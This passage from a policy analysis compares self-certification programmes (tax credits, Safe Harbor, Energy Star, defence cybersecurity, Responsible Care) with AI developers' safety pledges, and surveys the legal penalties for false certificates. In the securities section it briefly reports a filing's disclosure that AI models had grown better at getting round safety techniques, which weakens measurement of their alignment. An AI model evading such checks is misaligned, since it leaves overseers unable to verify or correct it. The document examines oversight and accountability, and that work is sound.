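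A credit for AI research could have the same problem if it depended on another agency's definitions or tests, because a future administration could abolish the tests without repealing the credit. Congress could guard against this by naming a substitute in the law, or by suspending payments whenever the tests are unavailable. A suspension would give claimants a strong reason to lobby for keeping the tests.

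Carbon storage is also a good example of when recapture works. If carbon dioxide leaks after a company has claimed the credit, the company may have to repay part of the credit. Under the regulations, recapture applies only to leaks that exceed the carbon newly stored that year, and it reaches back three years. If a site stores 100,000 tonnes in a year and 130,000 leak out, the company repays the credit on 30,000 tonnes, which is $2.55 million at $85 a tonne. The rule depends on having a physical measurement, a time limit and a price per tonne. There is no comparable unit for measuring how far a developer has departed from its safety framework.

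### Opportunity Funds certify themselves

Opportunity Funds resemble a developer's self-certificate more closely than any of these credits do. The 2017 tax act let investors postpone and reduce tax on capital gains by investing in designated low-income areas through a Qualified Opportunity Fund. A fund gains this status without needing an official's approval, by certifying itself on Form 8996, which it attaches to its annual tax return.

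The fund's main duty is to hold at least 90 percent of its assets in qualifying property. It measures the share twice a year, normally in the middle and on the last day of its tax year, and takes the average. A fund that falls short owes a penalty for each month unless it has a reasonable excuse. The monthly penalty is the shortfall multiplied by the annual interest rate on unpaid tax, divided by 12. If a fund has $100 million of assets and only $70 million qualifies, the shortfall is $20 million, and at 7 percent a year the penalty is about $117,000 a month.

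The test is clearer than most AI pledges. The fund files a percentage that an auditor can recalculate from bank statements, property deeds and a map of the zones. The penalty grows with the size and length of the breach, so a fund at 89 percent faces a smaller penalty than one at 20 percent over the same period. Missing the target doesn't automatically end the fund's status. The 2019 regulations let a fund give up its status voluntarily but set no procedure for the IRS to take it away.

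Investors must also report their holdings in each fund, so the IRS can look for investors who claim the tax benefit through a fund that never certified itself. This check is useful but weaker than the one for wages, because the investor and the fund both gain from the same claim. If they agree on an inflated value for a building, neither has a reason to correct it.

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the IRS would have trouble enforcing even these rules. The IRS planned to rely on data that it couldn't readily analyse, and some funds were partnerships with hundreds of investors. A 2025 law made the incentive permanent and required more detailed reports, with fines for funds that don't file them.

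The 90 percent test is easy to check partly because it covers only where a fund holds its assets. Congress wanted to help poor neighbourhoods, but a fund can pass by building luxury apartments in a designated area and fail despite creating hundreds of jobs a street outside the boundary. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an exact test of how many hours outsiders spent with a model even if those hours were of little use.

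### Jobs and investment at data centres

More than thirty American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and many attach conditions about investment and jobs. In Texas, one route requires at least $200 million of investment over five years and 20 permanent jobs paying at least 120 percent of the county's average wage. Virginia generally requires $150 million of investment and 50 jobs paying 150 percent of the local average wage, but it requires fewer jobs in poorer areas.

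Before a company can claim a tax incentive in Virginia, it must sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency. The agreement specifies how to count investment and jobs, when the company must reach its targets, and what it must repay if it doesn't. This leaves much less room to argue later about whether a contractor or a part-time guard counts as a job.

States have good records to check these claims against. Suppliers have copies of the equipment invoices, and local assessors value the equipment for property tax. Employers also file wage reports for unemployment insurance, so a company that invented employees to meet its target would owe a little more unemployment tax every quarter.

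The company benefits immediately because it doesn't pay sales tax when it buys the equipment. Texas charges 6.25 percent, so $200 million of equipment saves $12.5 million in state tax. If the data centre misses its targets, the state comptroller revokes the exemption, and companies that used it owe the tax with penalties and interest from the date of each purchase. As written, the rule is strict, because a centre that creates 19 jobs instead of the required 20 could lose the whole exemption.

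A state may not want to reclaim tax credits in full if that could bankrupt or drive away an employer it has spent years courting. Ohio had given General Motors more than $60 million in tax credits on the understanding that its Lordstown car plant would stay open for many more years. The company stopped making cars there in 2019. In a settlement the following year, it agreed to repay $28 million and spend another $12 million in the area. Ohio recovered less than half of the credits in cash, even though nobody disputed that the plant had closed.

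Wisconsin agreed to pay the electronics company Foxconn only after counting its jobs. For 2019, the company needed at least 520 eligible employees to receive any credits. The state counted 281 and paid nothing, so it didn't have to recover money from a major employer, and Foxconn had to ask for new terms.

The state data-centre conditions share a weakness with the AI credit. Twenty jobs for $200 million is one job per $10 million invested, so a large data centre can usually meet the target easily, and the state will rarely have grounds for recapture. Payroll records and invoices also can't show whether the company would have built the same centre without the exemption. The state can only estimate that, and an auditor can't disallow a claim because of an estimate.

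### Making the AI credit easier to check

The AI credit would be easier to check than most tax benefits because very few companies would claim it at the frontier. The IRS could examine six developers every year, though it can't audit every sole trader. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* reports that most estimates suggest extra enforcement raises more than twice what it costs. Six annual audits would cost little compared with credits of $10 million or more each.

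The IRS would still need help deciding what counts as safety research. Each developer could submit its projects to a panel of outside specialists before the year begins. The panel would approve or reject each project without knowing how much money depended on it, and would give each approved project a number. The tax form would reject a claim without a number, a check that the carbon-capture form lacked. Developers would keep ordinary payroll and computing records for each project, and the IRS would calculate the previous year's spending using the same definitions.

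The credit could also require claimants to let the IRS publish the amount of each claim and whether the agency disallowed any of it. Otherwise tax secrecy would keep the public from learning that a developer had claimed money for safety research it didn't do.

Linking the credit to safe conduct would require an outside auditor to check whether the developer had followed its framework, and a rule for recapturing the credit if it hadn't. The rule could follow the five-year schedule for business equipment, under which a developer that received $10 million and broke its framework in the third year would repay $6 million. In the earlier example, though, skipping two months of outside testing saved a developer $40 million every six months. That developer would still be $34 million better off after the repayment, so recapture could deter it only if the tax benefit were several times larger.

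## What happened in other programmes that relied on self-certification

The IRS can demand a claimant's records and defend its decision in court. Other programmes have let appliance makers, chemical manufacturers, American defence contractors and companies handling European data certify themselves, with much weaker powers to check their claims. Most of these programmes added outside checks only after someone showed how easily a false or careless claim got through.

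### Personal data from Europe

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, an American company could receive the data if it promised to follow seven privacy principles, such as telling people what it collected and letting them opt out. Every year the company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it was keeping the promise, and Commerce added the company to a public list. Nobody first inspected how the company handled data. If the company broke its promise, the FTC could charge it with deceiving the public.

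Few companies joined in the first year, and those that did complied poorly. A 2001 study contained no evidence that the Department of Commerce had taken significant action to oversee them, according to World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*.

The best-known check came from Chris Connolly, a private consultant at the Australian firm Galexia, who looked at Commerce's list and at companies' own websites. In *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), he counted 206 organisations that falsely claimed to be current members. Many had done so for years, and private seal schemes vouched for 36 of them.

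Of the roughly 1,100 genuine members, only 348 met the most basic requirements for enforcement and settling disputes, and Galexia thought it unlikely that many of those would satisfy the other six principles. Some privacy policies were two sentences long. Some companies sent complaints to an arbitration service that charged $350 to $800 an hour, and either didn't disclose the cost or expected the customer to share it. Connolly worked from public documents, so he could not tell whether a company with a proper privacy policy followed it.

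The FTC brought its first six cases over false claims of Safe Harbor membership in 2009. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six companies had once been members in good standing but had let their certification lapse and continued to claim it. Connolly, writing for Galexia, put the number of organisations making false claims at more than 300, so the FTC had acted against about 2 percent of them. The FTC's orders imposed no fine, although the deterrence formula given earlier requires a fine of 49 times the gain when the chance of detection is 2 percent.

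Safe Harbor membership lapsed automatically when a company missed its annual renewal, without anyone having to rule against it. But a customer who read only the company's website, and not the Commerce Department's list of members, wouldn't have known, so the company could keep much of the benefit. An automatic lapse works only if whoever grants the benefit checks the list first.

In 2013 Connolly still found that one in seven claims of Safe Harbor membership was false, according to Quartz's *Hundreds of American companies are lying about data privacy*. Galexia acknowledged that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat since its first study. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014) reports that in January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve more companies, including internet providers and National Football League teams.

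Later in 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals and had told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check.

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, mainly because of American government surveillance. Their replacement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, still relies on annual self-certification. A company can verify its own compliance or hire an outside reviewer, but a new member may not advertise its membership until the US Department of Commerce has reviewed its application. The framework handles lapse better than Safe Harbor did. The department removes companies that don't renew, publishes the reason, and searches for false claims of membership. A removed company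 must still protect any European data it keeps, so failing to renew doesn't end that duty. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

The FTC has brought several dozen cases under these successive arrangements. Most were over false claims of membership, which it can prove by comparing a company's website with the list of members. Cases about what a company did with the data are rarer. In 2021 the FTC accused Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, of breaking Privacy Shield principles by sharing users' health information with outside firms. European data-protection authorities noted in 2024 that the new framework had produced few complaints, and urged American officials to look for substantive breaches on their own initiative.

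### Energy Star's fictitious products

The EPA started Energy Star in 1992 as a label for products that use less energy than ordinary ones. Manufacturers promised that their products met the programme's limits, and for most products their own figures were the only evidence. The label was valuable because shoppers trusted it, federal agencies had to buy labelled products in many categories, and governments tied tax credits and rebates to it.

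Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested Energy Star by inventing four companies and submitting 20 fictitious products (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). The programme approved 15, rejected two and never responded about the other three, according to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*. The 15 included a gas-powered alarm clock. After the invented firms appeared on the official list of partners, real companies asked to buy from them. One investigator explained in Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the team had started with common products and, when those passed "without any real scrutiny", moved on to odder ones.

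GAO's test of the programme's controls showed that a dishonest manufacturer ran little risk of being caught when applying. The three-quarters figure is not an estimate of how many real labels were false. The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, and that verification worked in the two cases where Energy Star itself had chosen the verifying firm.

The rules changed within a year. Since 2011, manufacturers have been able to use the label only after a recognised laboratory has tested the product and an independent certification body has reviewed the results. Manufacturers can still test in their own laboratories if the certification body supervises. Certification bodies also retest some products each year, taking them from shops or warehouses where they can, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass with a specially prepared sample.

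Energy Star's main problem has since become political. In 2025 EPA officials planned to close the programme. Manufacturers and members of both parties objected, and Congress funded it again for 2026.

### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

American defence contractors often hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Their contracts require them to protect it with 110 security controls set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For years they could mostly "self-attest" that they complied by documenting a security plan, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*.

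The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined nine contractors from a list of 12,075 with contracts worth $1 million or more. It found deficiencies at all nine, including weak passwords and known but unfixed vulnerabilities. If half of all contractors had no deficiencies, the chance of finding them at all nine in a random sample would be about 1 in 500. The inspectors didn't choose the nine at random, so the result doesn't give an overall failure rate, but it is hard to reconcile with widespread compliance.

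The officials who awarded the contracts had no process for verifying the controls and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) also found that security was inconsistent at ten academic and research contractors, and that contracting officers hadn't verified compliance there either.

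Contractors now also report a score to the department. They start from 110 and subtract points for each missing control, so a bad score can be negative. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) describes a survey in which the average score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, the first year the average was positive. Confidence in the scores' accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services, so it benefits if contractors are worried.

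An average score of 51 shows that many contractors admit to large gaps. The rise may reflect real improvements, but the scores had also begun to matter more for winning contracts, which gave contractors a reason to overrate themselves. The fall in confidence makes overrating more plausible, though the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to make sure contractors complied, and simplified it in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have required an outside assessment for contracts at Level 2, which covers controlled unclassified information. The department suspended this phase on 13 July 2026.

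The suspension leaves two kinds of self-assessment, as the DoD CIO, the department's chief information officer, describes them:

- At Level 1, contractors that hold only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements, and affirm every year that they comply.
- At Level 2, contractors that hold controlled unclassified information assess themselves every three years against all 110 controls, and also affirm their compliance every year.

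The programme may not currently require more than these self-assessments from contractors at either level, although the government still carries out some inspections.

Level 2 has most of the parts of the made-up AI pledge but lacks a regular outside check. If a contractor doesn't affirm its compliance each year, its assessment lapses and it loses the status it needs to win certain contracts. A contractor with certain gaps can hold a conditional status while it closes them, with a long cure period of up to 180 days. The duty to protect the information comes from a separate contract clause, as Sacilotto, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*, so a contractor still has that duty after its status lapses.

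Cost was the main reason for the suspension. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the government's estimates for a small business as $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two figures describe similar companies, dropping the outside assessment would save only about a third of the cost. Most of the cost would then come from the security requirements and the paperwork.

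Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, also argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures only one moment. She is right about that limit, but self-assessments share it and are easier to falsify.

On 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts too. Its task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). At a congressional hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for an outside assessment, including preparing for it and fixing any problems. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he and other witnesses wanted the government to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer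 companies and systems would need the protection, but he didn't ask for a lower standard.

Outside assessors also need checking. In 2025 the DoD Inspector General found that the department had no quality assurance process to verify that the programme's accreditation body authorised only qualified assessors. Contractors still face fraud suits over inaccurate assessments, including one settled for $13 million in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). But seven years after inspectors found deficiencies at all nine contractors, the department still doesn't routinely require outside assessments.

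### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. Its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and reported to the association on their own progress. At first no outsider checked the reports, and there was no explicit penalty for falling short.

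Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American plants release each year, to compare each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

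Members' plants might have been harder to clean up, in which case the programme wouldn't be to blame. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for differences in who joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, which reduced the pressure to improve.

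In a companion study, the same researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Self-regulation may therefore work better where it helps companies do something that is already in their interest. If so, it would work better for AI developers' promises to protect model weights than for their promises to delay a profitable model.

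The association later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. These audits cover how a company manages its risks, but a company with an orderly system can still pollute heavily. The studies of pollution and accidents end before certification became compulsory, so they are evidence against the original design but can't show how much the reform helped.

Better evidence on outside auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements.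 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. This strongly supports the arrangement suggested earlier, in which an agency picks AI developers' auditors and a common fund pays them.

### What separated the better programmes from the worse

The table describes each programme before its main reform, with the Accord added for comparison.

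| Programme | Value of the benefit | Ease of measurement | Chance of an outside check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | High for companies that needed European data | Easy for membership, hard for the handling of data | Very low | Usually an order to stop |
| Energy Star | High, through sales, rebates and federal purchases | Easy, because a laboratory can test the product | Low for most products | Loss of the label |
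| Defence cybersecurity | Very high for companies that depend on defence contracts | Moderate: a fixed list of controls, but inside private networks | Low | Possible loss of contracts, or a fraud suit |
| Responsible Care | Modest: reputation and membership of the association | Easy for emissions, hard for management | None at first | No explicit penalty |
| White House Accord | Reputation | Easy for hiring an auditor, hard for whether controls work | High, but by an auditor the company hires | Reputation only |

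A valuable benefit wasn't enough to make participants comply. Defence contractors had the most to lose, but hardly anyone checked their claims, and inspectors found deficiencies at every company they examined. Energy Star was the easiest programme to reform because outsiders can measure a refrigerator's energy use without the manufacturer's help.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They studied seven American programmes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence. The programmes need capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and work less well when any of these is weak. The defence programme, for example, had detailed requirements and contracts to enforce them, but almost no verification.

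The RAND report sets out four ways to improve security at frontier AI developers. The ratings are the researchers' judgments.

- **Government-enforced standards** would come from a new law and apply to every high-risk developer, with inspections and penalties. RAND rates the likely security and compliance high, but also expects the heaviest burden on industry.
- **Authorisation for federal use** would let developers sell to the government if an outside assessor found their security adequate. RAND gives it a medium rating for security, compliance and burden.
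- **Industry-led certification** would rely on a consortium with outside audits, a public register and the power to decertify members. RAND rates both security and compliance medium-low, with little burden.
- **Self-regulation with government help** would leave companies free to choose their own practices. RAND rates both security and compliance low.

The Accord most closely resembles self-regulation, though it goes somewhat further by using external auditors. Authorisation for federal use resembles CMMC. In 2026 the department removed CMMC's outside check by memo, just before the check was due to become routine, which weakens the case for this kind of authorisation. A check that Congress had written into law would have been harder to remove.

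RAND suggests that companies may take industry-led rules more seriously because they feel some ownership of them. Responsible Care's early record on pollution gives little support to this idea, but RAND's version would include the audits and public disclosure that Responsible Care lacked at first. RAND's proposal also covers only security, where developers already have a commercial reason to prevent theft of their models. Companies would probably accept only weaker rules on delaying a release.

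### How far AI developers resemble these participants

The small number of frontier developers removes some of the problems. A false claim of membership could go unnoticed for years in Safe Harbor, which had more than 1,000 members, but not in the Accord, which has six signatories. The cost objection to CMMC is also much weaker here, because a fee that threatens a five-person company would make no noticeable difference to OpenAI or Google.

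The small number of frontier developers also causes difficulties. The Defense Department can replace one of its thousands of suppliers more easily than the government can replace one of a few frontier developers, so officials may hesitate to withdraw a benefit. Six companies are also too few for a study like King and Lenox's. If one signatory's models caused fewer incidents after it joined, nobody could tell statistically whether the pledge was responsible.

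AI developers are secretive, which makes them most like defence contractors, whose security outsiders can't judge without access to their networks. Chemical plants are a poor comparison in this respect, because the law required them to publish their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Without that record, King and Lenox would have had to rely on what companies told their own association. If all frontier developers had a similar duty to report computing use or serious incidents, researchers could compare those that made a pledge with those that didn't.

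Evaluators could adapt Energy Star's retests by buying access to a released model through an ordinary customer account and comparing its behaviour with that of the version the developer submitted for testing. This wouldn't require the developer's cooperation, and it could expose the selectively true certificate described earlier, in which testers received a model without the tools that customers had. It wouldn't work for models that a developer uses only internally. For those, an agency could use GAO's method to test the auditor. With the developer's cooperation, it could plant a few false entries in a copy of the training records and see whether the auditor found them.

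The largest difference between contractors and frontier developers is speed. A contractor's network changes between yearly affirmations, but a frontier developer can train a model, use it to help build the next one and release it within a year. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could begin and end 26 times in a year. A yearly certificate could cover all of these periods, but it would arrive too late for anyone to act on a breach.

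Energy Star certifies each product before it goes on sale and retests some later. AI developers could similarly file a certificate whenever a model completes its waiting period or a round of outside testing. They would then need the yearly certificate only for arrangements that change slowly, such as who sits on the board committee and who employs the auditor.

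## Legal penalties for a false certificate or a broken pledge

A developer that must certify each model soon after testing will sometimes have bad news to report. American law treats lying in the certificate much more harshly than breaking the pledge or openly changing it. The hypothetical pledge gives outside experts two months with each new model. A developer that releases a model after six weeks has broken the pledge, and if its chief executive then certifies that the testers had two months, the company has also lied. If the developer instead announces that testers will get only six weeks from now on, it has openly changed the pledge.

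A safety pledge is hard to enforce under contract law. Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and the public gives a developer nothing for a safety pledge. Courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and were harmed as a result, but few could show that relying on a company's promise of outside testing had harmed them. A company is also generally free to announce that it has changed its mind. But a false statement about what it has already done can break several laws, depending on who relied on the statement.

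### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under section 5.

A false certificate on a developer's website would fit this definition fairly well, especially if sales staff showed it to hospitals and banks. If the developer sent the certificate only to an auditor, the FTC would struggle to show that it affected a customer's choice, which is a good reason for a pledge to require publication.

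The FTC has also treated some broken promises as deception, mostly in privacy cases, and has acted against a company for changing a promise. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, settled charges that it had rented out customers' data after promising not to, and had applied a revised privacy policy to data it already held. The FTC would have a weaker case against an AI developer that revised its pledge to shorten its testing, because the developer's customers can usually stop buying, while Gateway's couldn't take their data back.

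A first offence usually leads only to an order to stop, as in the Safe Harbor cases, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's quickest way to recover money for customers. Breaking an order can bring a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, as adjusted in 2025, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy.

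State consumer laws can apply more broadly. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike over its public defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers, and rejected its argument that it was taking part in a political debate. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California voters have since limited such suits to people who lost money or property.

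On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation can end without charges, but the FTC can demand internal documents and compare them with what a company told the public.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A developer that sells shares to the public can also be liable to the buyers. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. The company has few defences, but directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

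Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. Tech Trenches quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay "for more than a month". Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, which was after 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November.

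The disclosure partly answers an earlier criticism that Anthropic had missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. The original start date was in November, so the company had not yet missed it when it filed, though it might have expected to.

The reported reasons for the delay also differ slightly. The October filing cited protection against theft, and Amodei's essay of 30 November added better alignment. Both can be true, since a company may find a second use for a delay. But if the certificate sketched earlier listed alignment as an original reason, an auditor should look for records from before the filing that show this.

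Liability under section 11 can be very large. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches. If a false statement inflated the price by 1 percent and the shares fell by that much when the truth came out, buyers would lose about $810 million.

For statements made outside the registration statement, such as the November essay, investors would normally sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They have to prove that the company made a false statement about something material, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because they relied on it. The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. A wilful violation can also be prosecuted as a crime, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison and a $5 million fine for an individual, and a fine of up to $25 million for a company. The rule covers private share sales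 too, so it also applies to a developer that isn't listed on a stock exchange.

Anthropic's first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027, after the planned start of pretraining. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act will require its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the report. If the report describes the delay, they will be personally vouching for a safety claim that only the company could check until then.

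However, a lie about safety may not hurt investors. Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, which would help a plaintiff argue that the delay was material. But if the company had secretly kept training, shareholders might have gained from the extra progress. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was also adding the stock that day, so the effect of the news is unclear. Shareholders can sue only for their own losses, and the public bears much of the risk from an unsafe model.

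### Why careful wording escapes liability

A company can face liability for describing something as a risk when it knows it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to disclose the delay instead of warning that the company might one day delay a model.

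The same principle applies to a more important passage, in which Anthropic noted that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The word "may" could mislead investors if the company already knew that its measurements had become much less reliable, but the warning was accurate if it didn't.

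Other wording is safer for the company because a plaintiff has to prove what its executives thought. A promise is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it was made. A 1995 federal law also protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't show that the speaker knew they were false. The law doesn't protect statements made in an initial public offering, though courts may still consider clear warnings.

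Opinions get similar treatment. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it, such as that the company's own lawyers disagreed. Very general statements carry even less legal risk. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against the health insurer Cigna. The court found Cigna's statements that it had policies for complying with the law too generic for investors to rely on.

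| What the developer writes | What would show that it was false or misleading |
|---|---|
| "Testers had this model from 3 March to 5 May" | Access logs with other dates |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Proof that executives didn't believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| "We intend to give testers two months" | Proof that the company had already decided not to |
| "We may have to delay a model" | Proof that it had already delayed one |
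| "Safety is our highest priority" | Usually nothing |

A statement can also be too cautious to disprove. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify capabilities it should restrict. A failed safeguard would not make that statement false. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also said it could be sued over harm its models cause. Such a suit would depend on the injury, whether or not the company had broken a pledge.

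### Certificates that support a government payment

A false certificate may violate the False Claims Act if the developer needs it to win a government contract. The government has to show that the company knowingly made or caused a false claim for payment, or used a false statement to support one, and that the falsehood was material to the payment. "Knowingly" covers deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it, so a chief executive can't sign without asking questions and later plead ignorance.

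A company that loses owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, at 2025 rates. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This could give a frontier developer's employee a strong incentive to sue if they know that the testing dates are wrong.

The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, shows how this works for a self-certificate. In January 2021 the company gave the Defense Department a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 its consultant told it the score was actually −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

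In the earlier example, a certificate made a developer eligible for contracts worth $60 million every six months. If a court awarded three times that sum, the developer would give back the $60 million and pay another $120 million. Honesty would then be the better choice under the deterrence formula if the chance of detection were above one in three. A court would award much less if the government had received a useful model and lost only the value of the missing tests.

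The government can also weaken a case by continuing to pay despite knowing about a breach. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that this is strong evidence that the breach wasn't material. Officials who depend on one of a few frontier developers may well keep paying.

The False Claims Act has little effect on developers that don't sell to the government. Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The White House Accord isn't tied to any payment, so a false claim to have followed it wouldn't by itself violate the Act.

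A federal agency could make lying riskier by receiving the certificate itself, even without paying the developer anything. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency, on a matter within its authority, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A convicted company can be fined up to $500,000 or, in most cases, twice what it gained from the crime, whichever is greater. Only federal prosecutors can bring the case, and they must prove that the signer knew the statement was false.

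### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers all three kinds of conduct. Since 1 January 2026, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million has had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework or how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

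A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have helped readers follow an earlier change at Anthropic. The company's AI Safety Levels are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, and in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first model under the third level without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024, and that the current version did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic's main list of changes didn't mention dropping the original promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

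Only California's attorney general can enforce these parts of SB 53. A court sets the penalty for each violation according to its severity, up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act doesn't, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Breaches of SB 53 are therefore more likely to come to light. CSIS also found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both laws before passing them, but not from Illinois SB 315. Without it, the attorneys general will depend heavily on company reports, leaks and the work of watchdog groups.

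Congress could also override either law. The administration wants a federal law to replace state AI rules, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge those rules in court. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although an Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would revise that part.

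### Alleged breaches of published frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused three developers of breaking their own frameworks. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

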